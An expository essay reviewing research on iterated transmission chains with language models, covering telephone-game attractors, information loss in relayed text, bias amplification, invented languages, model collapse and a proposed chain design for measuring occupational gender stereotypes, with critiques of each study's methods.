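In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps with six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and two sizes of Llama 3. Each chain began with one of 20 texts written by people, a mixture of news articles, scientific abstracts and social media comments. At every step of a chain, the model received the same one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. The researchers ran every combination of model, text and instruction five times.

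A program scored each text on four properties. Toxicity is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is rude or disrespectful. Positivity runs from −1 to 1 and depends on the emotional ratings of individual words. Difficulty is roughly the years of schooling a reader needs, and length is the number of characters.

One of the starting texts is an angry comment from a Vietnam veteran, who tells another commenter they are no friend of his and calls them a "hypocritical blow-hard". After GPT-3.5 rephrased it 50 times, the writer was still ending the friendship, but in the style of a polite complaint letter. When the instruction was to take inspiration from the text, the chain ended with an essay about authentic relationships, "infused with love and gratitude". When the instruction was to continue the text, the chain ended with a farewell to a dead friend. Each step of that chain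 passed on only the new text, so the model never saw the original comment after the first step.

In most cases the texts kept changing well after the first retelling. For example, their difficulty changed little after one retelling but a great deal over a long chain.

### An attractor's position and strength

To summarize where the chains were heading, Perez and colleagues compared each property in the starting text with the same property 50 steps later. They fitted a straight line,

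final value = I + s × starting value,

where I is the intercept and s is the slope. They then assumed that another 50 steps would change the text by the same rule. The value stops changing when it equals I plus s times itself, which gives

position = I / (1 − s) and strength = 1 − s.

Suppose the line for positivity has an intercept of 0.4 and a slope of 0.2. The attractor's strength is then 1 − 0.2, or 0.8, and its position is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. A text that starts at −0.5 should reach 0.3 after 50 steps and 0.46 after 100, because every 50 steps remove 80% of the remaining distance to 0.5. The start would have no effect on the average result if the slope were zero, and there would be no pull if the slope were one and the intercept zero.

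The strength depends on the length of the chain, so strengths from chains of different lengths aren't comparable. If the distance shrinks by the same fraction at every step, a strength of 0.8 over 50 steps means that each step removes about 3% of the remaining distance. The same chains would have a strength of only 0.28 over ten steps.

By this definition, every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor. As a check, the researchers fitted lines to the first ten steps and compared the predicted positions with the texts at step 50. Judged by eye, the texts had moved in the predicted directions, although one predicted position was outside the plotted range. This can happen with a weak attractor, because the formula then divides by a small number. With a slope of 0.9, raising the intercept from 0.02 to 0.05 moves the predicted position from 0.2 to 0.5.

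### What makes an attractor stronger or moves it

The instruction had a large effect on how strong the attractors were. They were strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it (95% interval for the difference, 0.22 to 0.42). These tasks differ in more than how much freedom they allow, so Perez and colleagues also varied freedom within a single task, asking Llama 3 8B to take inspiration from a text while making changes that ranged from "very minor" to "radical". Attractors were again stronger when the model had more freedom, except for length, perhaps because a text's meaning can change radically without its length changing.

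Raising the temperature strengthened Llama 3 8B's attractors when the model rephrased a text or took inspiration from it, but not when it continued the text. The researchers suggest that randomness loosens the constraints of a strict task but has little effect when the task is already open-ended.

Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties, and they were close to zero. To test whether this came from training models to be polite, the researchers compared the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Instruction training strengthened the attractors but hardly moved them, so the base models were already drifting toward non-toxic text. The researchers think developers may have removed toxic material from the training data. Another possible reason is that most ordinary writing isn't toxic, so almost any rewriting of an insult will make it milder.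 Instruction training had a clearer effect on style, moving the attractors toward shorter, more difficult texts.

Which of two models produces less toxic text can change over the course of a chain. When models took inspiration from one of the texts, Mistral 7B's first version was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine steps Llama's versions were much less toxic than Mistral's. Perez and colleagues argue that a developer who tested only single answers might therefore choose the wrong model for a system in which models pass text to one another. This example comes from a single starting text, with five chains per model, so we don't know how often such reversals happen.

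The researchers also alternated Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B within a chain. The attractor was often, but not always, between those of the two models. Learners who combine a fixed prior with the proportion they observe would always settle between their separate averages. An endpoint outside that range could mean that one model's wording changes how the other rewrites, or that the estimated positions are imprecise.

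### When one line hides two destinations

For both Llama 3 models, the positivity scores formed two clusters as the chains went on, which a single line can't describe. Suppose the starting texts are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and every text that starts below zero ends at −0.6 while every text that starts above zero ends at 0.6. The fitted line has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of zero, so the formula gives a weak attractor at zero, even though there are two strong attractors and no chain ends near zero.

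The formula would also give a misleading result for coin chains from a model that repeats the proportion it sees. The chains' average never changes, so the line has a slope of one and the strength is zero, even though every chain ends at all heads or all tails. Perez and colleagues also plotted the full distribution of scores at every step, which revealed the two Llama clusters.

Some of Mistral 7B's chains filled up with hashtags. In one, where the model was continuing a text about making xiangqi (Chinese chess) accessible to people with disabilities, the number of hashtags rose from 12 to 283 in a single step, and by step 45 the text consisted only of hashtags with brief descriptions. The researchers compare this to the collapse that can occur when each model in a chain is trained on the previous model's output, but here the weights never changed. A page of hashtags is most naturally continued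 with more hashtags, so the pattern can sustain itself once it starts. The researchers filtered the hashtags out of the main analysis because they would have distorted the results.

### A hundred steps with one instruction

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara used longer chains and more specific measurements. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps for each starting text, all with Gemini 3.0 Flash at a temperature of 1. At each step, they told the model that the text came from an AI agent and instructed it to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". After the last step, the model rewrote the text once more for a human reader.

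The first study used an invented 195-word news report about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. The report contained 26 trackable details, including names, dates, percentages and quotations. On average, 8.8 survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, the vote count survived 30% of the time, and hedges such as "likely to increase" had a half-life of one step. Rewriting the report for a human reader restored almost none of the lost details.

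The report also shrank to about 50 words. Its tracked details rose from 13 to nearly 18 per 100 words, so the chain packed the remaining facts more tightly instead of replacing them with generalities. One would expect this from an instruction to keep the important parts.

The second study tested expressed certainty, using ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight. In the most cautious version the connection was "speculative", and in the most confident one weight loss was "a biological certainty". The versions' certainty scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, initially spanned 4.81 points. After 100 steps, the cautious texts had become more confident and the confident ones more cautious, which narrowed the range to 0.60, centred on about 4.4.

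The five most cautious and five most confident versions were 3.06 points apart on average at the start and 0.25 apart at the end. This is a slope of about 0.08, or a strength of 0.92 over 100 steps. Ghafouri and Ferrara interpret this narrowing as the effect of a default level of certainty that the model imposes on what it relays.

The texts moved in both directions, so the model can't simply have been adding confidence. But it may have been only deleting words. Deleting "might be considered by some" turns a cautious claim into a plain statement, and deleting "undeniably" and "supreme" does the same to a boastful one. Gemini was also presumably trained on text about sweeteners, and may have moved every version toward an assessment of the evidence it learned there. Because the study used only one topic, it can't distinguish a default level of certainty from a learned assessment of sweeteners.

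The third study began with a balanced text that set out three views on how organizations should handle personal data. On average, 0.91 views remained at the end. The researchers counted a view as present if at least two of its keywords appeared, so they could have missed a view that survived in different words. The share of texts that acknowledged a trade-off fell from 100% to 59%.

The way the texts presented the disagreement changed too. A language model acting as judge rated them from 1 (views that people hold) to 5 (an analytical framework, such as "three pillars"). The average rose from 1.33 to 3.29, but few of the final texts were rated near the middle of the scale. The final ratings had a standard deviation of 1.88, close to the largest possible with that average. If the judge gave whole-number ratings, at least 85% of the texts must have received a 1 or a 5. The chains had therefore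 split into two groups, much like the Llama chains.

The judge also rated how prescriptive each text was. Ghafouri and Ferrara emphasize that the average score stayed low, rising only from 1.04 to 1.88 out of 5. But the final scores had a standard deviation of 1.46, and with that average, the standard deviation could not have exceeded about 1 if every text had scored 3 or less. Some chains must therefore have ended in clearly prescriptive texts.

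### Political arguments

The fourth study tested which arguments remain in retellings when there isn't room for all of them. One text was about allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes, and the other was about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Each contained one strong and one weak argument for each side. Ghafouri and Ferrara based this classification on earlier research into which arguments people find persuasive, and checked it with a language model as judge.

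The researchers measured survival by the share of an argument's eight key phrases that remained. Strong arguments kept 0.25 of their phrases (two of eight), and weak ones kept 0.14 (about one). Arguments for and against the proposals survived about equally well (0.19 and 0.20). When each chain carried only one argument, the advantage of strong arguments shrank to 0.04 for housing and slightly reversed for the speaker. They conclude that the chain filters arguments by quality, not ideology, and mostly when the arguments compete.

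The phrase lists alone could produce this result for the speaker text. A summary that only named the four considerations (free expression, educational value, physical safety and institutional reputation) would treat them all identically. But "free expression" would match two entries on its list, because "expression" is a separate entry, and "physical safety" would also match "safety". The two weak arguments would match one entry each. The summary would therefore score 0.25 for the strong arguments and 0.125 for the weak ones. The gap of 0.125 is nearly as large as the 0.133 that the researchers found for this text.

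The order of the arguments may have contributed too. In both texts the strong arguments came first and third, and the weak ones second and fourth. Shuffling them between chains would have shown whether position mattered.

This objection applies less to the finding that neither side had an advantage, because each side had one strong and one weak argument. But that finding comes from two issues and one model, so it is not good evidence that the model has no political leanings.

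### Emotion

The fifth study used social media posts by someone leaving a job after five years to move to Seattle. Its first part used five versions, ranging from a flat announcement to one that begins "I'M SHAKING". A language model rated the emotional intensity of each from 1 to 7.

| Version | Intensity at the start | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| Low | 3.16 | 1.83 |
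| Medium | 4.02 | 3.17 |
| High | 5.05 | 1.50 |
| Very high | 6.75 | 3.65 |

Every version became calmer, and Ghafouri and Ferrara describe a common equilibrium at an intensity of about 2. The table doesn't really support this, because the endpoints range from 1.06 to 3.65 and are no longer in their original order. A line fitted to these five pairs has a slope of 0.46 and an intercept of 0.29, which puts the attractor at about 0.5, below the bottom of the scale. Each intensity level also had only one post, so the low result for the "high" version may come from its wording.

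When the researchers combined five such posts by different people into one text, the gap between the most and least intense parts shrank from 4.54 points to 1.29, almost entirely because the most intense part became calmer.

In the second part of the study, five versions of the post each expressed a different emotion. The judge chose which of the five emotions best described each text.

| Original emotion | Still recognized after 100 steps | After rewriting for a human reader |
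|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Most of the hopeful posts turned into joyful ones. Of the posts that initially expressed disgust, 61% ended up hopeful and 33% anxious. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that simple emotions survive better than those involving a moral judgment or a view of the future. However, the judge had no "none of these" option. A neutral statement that someone is moving to Seattle for a new job might well count as hopeful if the alternatives are anger, anxiety, disgust and joy.

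More surprisingly, the last column shows that anxiety remained almost intact after a hundred retellings between AI agents, but a single rewriting for a human reader removed it from most of the posts, usually replacing it with hope. The researchers attribute this to training that rewards helpfulness, which may make the model more encouraging.

### What human readers noticed

In each of the five studies, about 200 people read either an original text or the version produced by the chain and the final rewriting. Readers of the original library report answered 81% of factual questions correctly, while readers of the final version answered 42% correctly. Readers rated the final version of the campus speaker text much less fair to both sides than the original (4.46 versus 6.46 out of 7), although their support for hosting the speaker hardly differed. The final versions of the emotional posts seemed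 less genuine to readers than the originals.

The sweetener texts, on the other hand, became more credible, with ratings rising from 3.78 to 4.42 out of 7 for the cautious text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for the confident one. Ghafouri and Ferrara warn that AI-relayed text may gain authority while losing substance. Their results only partly support this, since the gain in credibility and the loss of facts occurred in different texts. The original sweetener texts were also deliberately overcautious or overconfident, so a more measured version would seem more credible.

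No group in the tests read a one-step summary of the same length. Any 50-word summary of the library report would leave out most of its details, so we can't tell how much of the readers' loss came from the hundred steps. For the emotional posts, much of the change may have come from the final rewriting.

### Is an attractor a prior?

Perez and colleagues define an attractor as the fixed point of a repeated process, partly to avoid assuming that language models have priors the way people do. Ghafouri and Ferrara don't call their end states priors either, but they come closer to doing so when they write that the chains reveal "the implicit norms embedded in AI systems".

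An attractor calculated from a line fitted to the first and last values in a set of chains may or may not reflect a prior. In Xu and Griffiths's model of memory, each reproduction of a fish's width keeps a fixed fraction of its distance from the prior mean, so the fitted line would put the attractor at that mean. If a language model retold stories in the same way, the attractor would be the model's average expectation. But a program that cuts every text to its first 50 words would also produce an attractor, at 50 words, without having any expectations.

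For length, Gemini's instruction was uncomfortably close to the program in the example. Gemini was told to share the important parts, which implies that some parts are unimportant and that the text should get shorter. From the library report's final length of 50 words, we can learn how Gemini interprets that instruction, but not how long it expects news reports to be. Gemini may have dropped many of the missing facts, hedges and viewpoints for the same reason.

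Retelling chains may also lack the single stationary distribution that the convergence theorem describes. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, point out that one isn't guaranteed, because a chain may, for example, get locked into a cycle. They had models rephrase single sentences 50 times, in one condition always taking the most probable next word. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5 7B switched back and forth between "begin" and "start", and Llama 3.1 8B ended up alternating between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue". These cycles are stable and differ between models, but they reflect word choice, not beliefs about prologues. With random sampling, the chains usually produced many more distinct sentences before repeating themselves.

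In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found similar two-step cycles in longer texts and in other tasks, including back-and-forth translation. Each new paraphrase tended to resemble the one from two steps earlier. At every step, their program kept the most probable of ten candidates, which is close to maximizing probability and probably made cycles more likely. Average scores for toxicity or positivity would not reveal such a cycle, because two paraphrases of the same sentence usually score about the same.

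Conversations can settle in a similar way. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had seven models debate 20 controversial topics with copies of themselves. Each model's debates settled into a characteristic pattern of behaviour that did not depend on the topic, so the pattern looks more like a habit of conversation than an expectation about any of the issues.

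### What changing the instruction can separate

The simplest way to test how much an instruction affects a chain's end state is to change the instruction. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a critique of social simulations with language models, describes such a test. In an earlier telephone game with 15 agents, each agent had to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the messages drifted from the original significantly faster, and the drift did not differ significantly from that of agents told to be as inaccurate as possible. The original chains were therefore accurate largely because the agents were told to be.

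Nobody has reported the equivalent test for Gemini's library report. If the instruction were to pass on everything and the text still shrank to 50 words, the phrase "the important parts" could not be the cause. Ghafouri and Ferrara acknowledge that they used only one relay instruction. Their final rewrite for a human reader kept the facts and removed most of the anxiety, but the new prompt both mentioned a human reader and no longer mentioned the important parts, so either change could explain the result.

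Rewording an instruction is a weaker test than changing the task. Perez and colleagues tried five wordings of each of their instructions on Llama 3 8B and got similar attractors, which rules out an accident of phrasing. But all five versions of "rephrase" were requests for a paraphrase, so any effect of paraphrasing itself would appear in all of them.

Bayesian theory more specifically predicts that if each step passes on less information, a chain should lose the influence of its starting text faster but end in the same place. More open instructions did speed up this loss, but positivity also settled higher when the instruction was to take inspiration from the text or continue it than when it was to rephrase it, by about 0.1 to 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. This counts against a prior on positivity that is the same under every instruction. It doesn't rule out a prior that depends on the prompt,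 because a model's prior for "a new original text" could reasonably be more positive than its prior for a paraphrase.

Experimenters could also vary the strictness of the instruction to look for a constant habit. As with the fish widths, a chain magnifies a small, constant error, and it should do so most under the strictest instructions, which keep each step close to the previous text. If a model adds 0.05 to a text's positivity at every step, the chain settles 0.5 too high when 90% of a text's distance from the expected value survives each step, but only 0.1 too high when 50% survives. In the chains of Perez and colleagues, positivity was lowest under the strictest instruction, so a small, constant upward push can't explain the difference between the tasks. This comparison assumes the habit is equally strong under every instruction, and the positions of weak attractors are imprecise.

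An end state may not be a prior even if it survives every change of instruction. The two-step cycles persisted when Wang and colleagues picked one of four paraphrasing prompts at random at each step, and when they alternated between four models. A habit of writing in a measured tone could also persist through such changes.

To separate a habit from an expectation, researchers need to change the content while keeping the instruction the same. They could repeat the certainty study with ten versions of a well-established claim, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, and ten versions of a doubtful one. If both sets settled at 4.4, the model would have a default tone. If the versions of the well-established claim settled much higher, the model's view of the evidence would be affecting the result, and the end of the chain would partly reflect what the model expects to be true.

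## Chains that teach invented languages or retrain the model

In a retelling chain, the next model can copy the text it receives. Other chains pass on a set of examples, and the next model has to infer the rule behind them, as the learners in Kirby's simulations did. The examples can describe a puzzle, illustrate an invented vocabulary or serve as training data for a new version of the model. The end point of such a chain depends partly on how well the model learns from examples.

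### Passing on a rule

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, argue that repeated transmission amplifies whatever biases a model starts with. Each learner in their chain adopts the rule it finds most probable given the examples it sees, then uses that rule to write examples for the next learner. The researchers conclude that the chain ends at a peak of the prior, so it would show which rule a model favours but not how strongly.

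This can't be true of every chain of maximizers. In the earlier two-language example, maximizers with 90% reliable utterances kept switching languages forever, even though one of them had a prior of 0.7. The argument also assumes that language models maximize. Ren and colleagues reason that a model writing new examples from a prompt in effect picks the most likely rule first, which is plausible when the examples leave little doubt about the rule. When several rules remain possible, an exact Bayesian would in effect sample one of them, and its chain would converge to the full prior distribution.

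They tested the argument on a puzzle about a light, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B. Each of five objects turns the light on, doesn't, or has an undetermined effect, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible rules. The model saw a few examples, wrote down a rule and used it to write examples for the next generation. Its uncertainty about the rule fell almost to zero over the generations, and fell faster at lower temperatures. The theory predicts this, but it could also happen because examples written from a definite rule leave little doubt about that rule, whichever one it is.

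The researchers couldn't measure the prior, because the models needed at least one example before they could propose a rule. Instead, they changed it by renaming one object "screen" and adding a sentence to the prompt such as "Turn off the screen after the experiment." The chains then moved toward rules in which the screen was off, and moved faster when the prompt favored this more strongly. When only one object in the starting rule turned on the light, five of the six prompts led to near-certainty about the screen. The bias spread less easily when four objects turned on the light. If the starting rule no longer affected the chains, they would end the same way in both cases, so some of them either needed more time or had settled on different peaks of the distribution.

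### A filter between generations

Many systems check or rank a model's output before using it in the next round. For learners that sample, the effect of such a filter is easy to calculate. Suppose the prior gives three rules probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the learner has to sample again whenever it picks the first. This is equivalent to giving the first rule a prior probability of zero, so the chain settles at 60% and 40% for the other two. Ren and colleagues conclude that a chain of maximizers ends at a peak among the rules that the filter allows.

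In their test, two rules fitted all eight starting examples and differed only in whether the screen was on or off. The table shows the share of chains whose final rule fitted all eight examples and had the screen off.

| Model | No filter | Model checks its own rule | Program checks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, older version | 15% | 20% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, newer version | 0% | 35% | 55% |
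| Claude 3 Haiku | 30% | 15% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10% | – | 30% |

The percentages are all multiples of five, so each probably comes from about 20 chains. With so few chains, the drop for Claude when it checked its own rules could be chance. The program's checks helped every model, but they compared each new rule with the original eight examples, so the starting data remained part of the chain throughout. An experimenter measuring the model's prior would have to omit this kind of filter.

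In another experiment, a model invented acronyms using those it had produced in the previous round as examples. Ren and colleagues counted an acronym as easy if it was also a common English word. Chains that started with 4 to 10 easy acronyms out of 20 ended with more than 92% easy ones, and chains that started with two ended with 44%. When a filter let the model see only hard acronyms, 22% to 50% of its new ones were still easy, so its preference for common words evidently persisted even when all the examples went against it. The researchers write that this filter pushed the share of easy acronyms below its starting level, but their figures show this for only one of the five starting levels.

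Ren and colleagues also retrained Llama 2 7B over several rounds on its own answers, which another model had ranked for helpfulness, and the answers kept getting longer. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed this growth without making the answers less helpful. The extra length may therefore have come from the ranking model's preferences as well as from any bias in Llama.

### Invented languages

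A language with one word for everything is the easiest to learn but useless for communication. Kirby and his colleagues found that transmission alone produces such degenerate languages in human chains, and that compositional languages appear when people also have to communicate with each other.

In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) had copies of Llama 3 70B learn artificial languages and use them in a communication game. After 15 simulations with single pairs, they ran six chains of eight generations. The languages became easier to learn, as they do in human chains, but also longer and more ambiguous. The rise in structure across generations was not statistically significant. The study had no human participants of its own, so it supports only a loose comparison with people.

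*Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2025) compares language models directly with people. It extends the method of Zhu and Griffiths to repeat an experiment in which 20 human chains passed on invented colour words for 13 generations. The model chains began with words assigned to colours at random. In each generation, the model saw examples such as three numbers labelled "Tovo", with no mention of colour, and then labelled all 330 colours in a standard chart. A sample of those labels became the next generation's examples.

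All four models organized the colours into more regular groups, and within about four generations their vocabularies were close to the best possible trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, as human colour vocabularies are. Gemini 2.0's vocabularies covered the whole range of complexity found in human languages, while Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B ended with simpler ones.

The results from those three models could reflect difficulty learning from many examples rather than a prior that favours languages with few colour words. In the hardest condition, the prompt had 84 examples of 14 words, and most of the models immediately fell back to simple vocabularies. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that these models are worse at learning from so many examples. A model that can't keep 14 words apart will pass on fewer, whatever its prior. The chains may also have drawn on what the models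 had already learned about colour, because a model may recognize three numbers between 0 and 1 as a colour code.

*GlossoGen* (2026), whose co-authors include Kirby, Stengel-Eskin and Sander, let pairs of models invent a language for a practical purpose. One model could see the symptoms of a cube-shaped alien, and the other had the instructions for treating it. Each character they sent used up one second of their time. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 kept to English when they had 2,000 seconds. When they had 150 seconds and could talk freely between rounds, they often developed codes. In one of GPT-5.4's codes, "@L12gA" meant a gentle 12-second tone at all six faces, starting from the left. The pairs still failed most of their attempts under the 150-second limit.

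The codes had some of the structure of human languages. Models could sometimes write and understand combinations they had never used, and when they used the right parts, they rarely put them in the wrong order. The codes also had irregular expressions. The researchers then replaced the model that saw the alien with a newcomer, which could read up to ten earlier rounds but not the discussions in which the original pair had agreed on the code. Newcomers did better when they had read more rounds. They also asked what codes meant, but less often when they could work out the meaning from the parts. Llama 3.3 70B never invented a code but could partly learn Sonnet's.

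This was a single handover, so it can't show where a chain of newcomers would end. The structure came from the time limit and from open discussion, and different runs of the same model produced different codes, so none of the codes can be read as the language the model's prior favors. The experiment also had no human group.

### Retraining the same model for ten generations

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 50,000 passages of text, had it continue 50,000 short prompts, and used the continuations to train the next generation. They did this for ten generations and repeated the experiment with Mistral 7B. Each generation started from the original base model, so only the text passed down the chain. This setup is close to the one in the convergence proof, where every learner begins with the same prior.

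The researchers compared three conditions: keeping all the generated text, keeping a random 70%, and keeping the 70% that a larger model scored highest on question answering, consistency and summarization. The third condition stood in for the need to communicate. They measured compositionality by how closely differences in sentences' meaning matched differences in their grammatical form. The results for Llama were as follows.

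| Starting text and filter | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, no filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Ordinary text, random filter | 0.41 | – | 0.33 |
| Ordinary text, quality filter | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Artificially regular text, no filter | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

Guo and colleagues use Kirby's findings to explain why compositionality rose and then fell. In their account, transmission first makes the language more systematic because systematic language is easier to learn, then degrades it because nothing requires it to be useful. But the early rise might have come from removing irregularities from the human text. They ran chains that began with perfectly regular text to rule this out, but compositionality rose by only 0.02 in those chains, which is weak support for the paper's main claim.

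Unlike the random filter, the quality filter clearly made a difference. But it also added a larger model's judgment at every generation, and it may have worked simply by removing garbled passages. No model had to understand another's message to complete a task.

Guo and colleagues suggested that chains converge to the prior from any start, because the final scores were similar, at 0.31 and 0.33. But the score in the unfiltered chain with ordinary text was 0.38 at generation seven and still falling at generation ten, so the two chains' scores may have happened to be close while both were still falling.

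### Losing rare cases without a prior

*Context Collapse* (2026) defines model collapse as the degradation of a model's output after repeated training on the output of its earlier versions. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, described an irreversible loss of rare cases. Chance alone can cause such a loss, even when it looks like the effect of a prior against rare cases.

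A word form with a 1% share has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 examples. If learners repeat the shares they see, a form that doesn't appear never returns, but its average share across many chains stays at 1%, as in the coin chains of a model that repeats proportions. A prior against the form would lower this average, and a prior in its favour could bring a lost form back.

*ForTIFAI* (2025) gives an example in which each generation fits a normal distribution to a finite sample of the previous generation's output. The distribution eventually collapses even with the standard estimates, and it collapses sooner when the researchers add noise to those estimates. With the standard estimates, the variance shrinks on average as fast as the variation in those coin chains does at the same sample size.

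Chance can explain little of Llama's loss of grammatical diversity. A construction found in one passage per thousand would appear about 50 times in each training set. If the model reproduced it at exactly the rate in its training data, chance would eliminate it within ten generations in fewer than one chain in 1,000. But the rarest quarter of the constructions kept only 32% of its original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%.

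The settings that Guo and colleagues used to generate text are a more likely cause. They set the temperature to 0.8 and allowed only the most probable words, up to a combined probability of 95%. Suppose two forms are interchangeable and one has a 10% share. The temperature setting cuts that share to 6% in the first generation. In the second, it would cut the share to 3%, but the other form's 97% already exceeds the 95% limit, so the rarer form disappears. This would happen even with unlimited data and a model that learned every share perfectly. The order in which constructions disappeared closely followed a curve from research on people, but these settings also remove the rarest forms first.

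Over ten generations, the share of regular forms in a set of 200 English verbs rose from 62% to 87%, and regularity also increased in German and Turkish. By the third generation, "wrung" was turning into "wringed", a form that ordinary text hardly ever contains, while very common irregular forms such as "went" lasted much longer. The model must have extended the regular pattern itself, because sharpening favours forms that are already common, and chance can remove "wrung" but can't supply a replacement.

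### What a model expects and what it learns easily

The base model's training data presumably contained "wrung" far more often than "wringed", so the model would have written "wrung" if prompted. A chain with fixed weights would draw on this prior at every step. If fine-tuning worked like Bayesian updating from the same prior, the retrained chain would also have returned to "wrung". It moved toward "wringed" instead because each generation had to relearn its verbs from the previous generation's text, and a rule that covers thousands of verbs is easier to learn than an exception that appears a few times.

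In Bayesian theory, a hypothesis with a high prior is also easy to learn, because it needs little evidence. In a language model, a high prior and ease of learning may not coincide, because fine-tuning changes the weights by a procedure that need not follow Bayes' rule. The results of fine-tuning also depend on choices such as the number of passes through the data. The chains with invented colour words are an intermediate case. The model's weights stay fixed, but it has no established meaning for "Tovo", so the outcome depends heavily on what it can learn from the prompt.

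Researchers could measure the effect of fine-tuning by starting chains with text sampled from the base model at a temperature of 1, with no words excluded. If fine-tuning were Bayesian updating from the model's own expectations, the chains would on average stay where they began. If "wringed" still spread across many such chains, fine-tuning would have to be the cause.

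## How a chain could measure a model's values, stereotypes and beliefs

Estimation chains are the easiest kind to adapt for measuring stereotypes. The share of women in an occupation, for example, is a proportion, so the design and mathematics of Zhu and Griffiths's coin chains carry over directly. Moral and political values are harder to study this way, because a program can't draw data from a value as it can from a proportion.

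### A chain for one stereotype

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of cleaners a model expects to be women. The researcher tells the model that a computer has picked ten cleaners at random from a large American company and that one of them is a woman, then asks how many of 100 cleaners at the company would be women. If the model answers 52, a program draws ten new people, each with a 52% chance of being a woman, and puts the new number of women into a fresh conversation. The researcher mentions the random selection to tell the model which likelihood applies.

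The question is about one unnamed company because the share varies between companies, so even a model with accurate information has to be uncertain about it. A model may have memorized the national share, and would then be right to ignore a sample of ten.

Now suppose that the model's prior is Beta(8, 2), as if it had already met eight women and two men, and that it samples its answers from the posterior. One chain might run like this:

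| Step | Women among the ten | Posterior | Posterior mean | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Beta(9, 11) | 45% | 52 |
| 2 | 6 | Beta(14, 6) | 70% | 66 |
| 3 | 7 | Beta(15, 5) | 75% | 81 |
| 4 | 9 | Beta(17, 3) | 85% | 79 |
| 5 | 7 | Beta(15, 5) | 75% | 70 |
| 6 | 8 | Beta(16, 4) | 80% | 86 |

Under the convergence formula for proportions, each step halves the starting value's influence. The average answer across many chains is therefore 45% after one step, 71% after three and 78% after five. The answers eventually follow the prior, which has a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 12 points. About one answer in 50 should then be below 50%, and more than one in five above 90%.

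A model that merely repeats the proportion it sees would behave quite differently.

| | Sampler, starting at 1 in 10 | Sampler, starting at 9 in 10 | Repeater, starting at 1 in 10 | Repeater, starting at 9 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average after 1 step | 45% | 85% | 10% | 90% |
| Average after 3 steps | 71% | 81% | 10% | 90% |
| Average after 12 steps | 80% | 80% | 10% | 90% |
| Where the chains end | Spread around 80% | Spread around 80% | 90% at no women, 10% at all women | 10% at no women, 90% at all women |

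If a model with the Beta(8, 2) prior always gave the posterior mean instead of sampling from the posterior, its chain would still settle at an average of 80%, but with a standard deviation of 7 points instead of 12.

### Accurate belief or stereotype?

An endpoint of 80% would be accurate for an occupation in which women hold 80% of the jobs, but 34 points too high for cleaners, 46% of whom are women according to US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026). Models can also underrepresent women. The four image generators in that study drew women in only 8–20% of their pictures of cleaners and 1–18% of their pictures of scientists, although 48% of scientists are women.

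The comparison works only if the model's answers and the statistics describe the same people. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) matches "scientist" to an official category that includes the social sciences. A model that took "scientist" to mean "physicist" could give a lower share of women without being wrong. The prompt should therefore use the official category's name and give the country and year. Even then, the average over companies can differ somewhat from the national share if large companies employ a different mix of people from small ones.

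A researcher needs to test several occupations to tell whether a model underestimates women's share of jobs everywhere or exaggerates the differences between occupations. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) separates these errors by comparing the gender of invented workers in 41 occupations with official shares. The models produced too few women in occupations dominated by men and too many in those dominated by women. In the median occupation, where women hold about 36% of the jobs, the models' share of women was 6 points too low. A researcher could plot the endpoints of chains against official shares in the same way.

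The program that turns a model's probabilities into text can cause some of the exaggeration. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) studied LLaDA, a model that fills in the words of a text in varying order. LLaDA gave a 66% probability to a story's manager being a woman, but its default program wrote a female manager in only 21% of stories. At each step the program keeps the words with the highest probabilities, so it tends to discard the less likely pronoun. The text it has already written can also make the next choice more likely to be male.

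Official figures are unnecessary if the facts rule out any difference between two groups. Suppose a company hires 200 people and assigns them by lottery, half to repair machines and half to look after visitors' children. The lottery gives no reason to expect more women in either team, so the chains for the two teams should settle at the same share of women, and any gap between them would have no basis in the facts.

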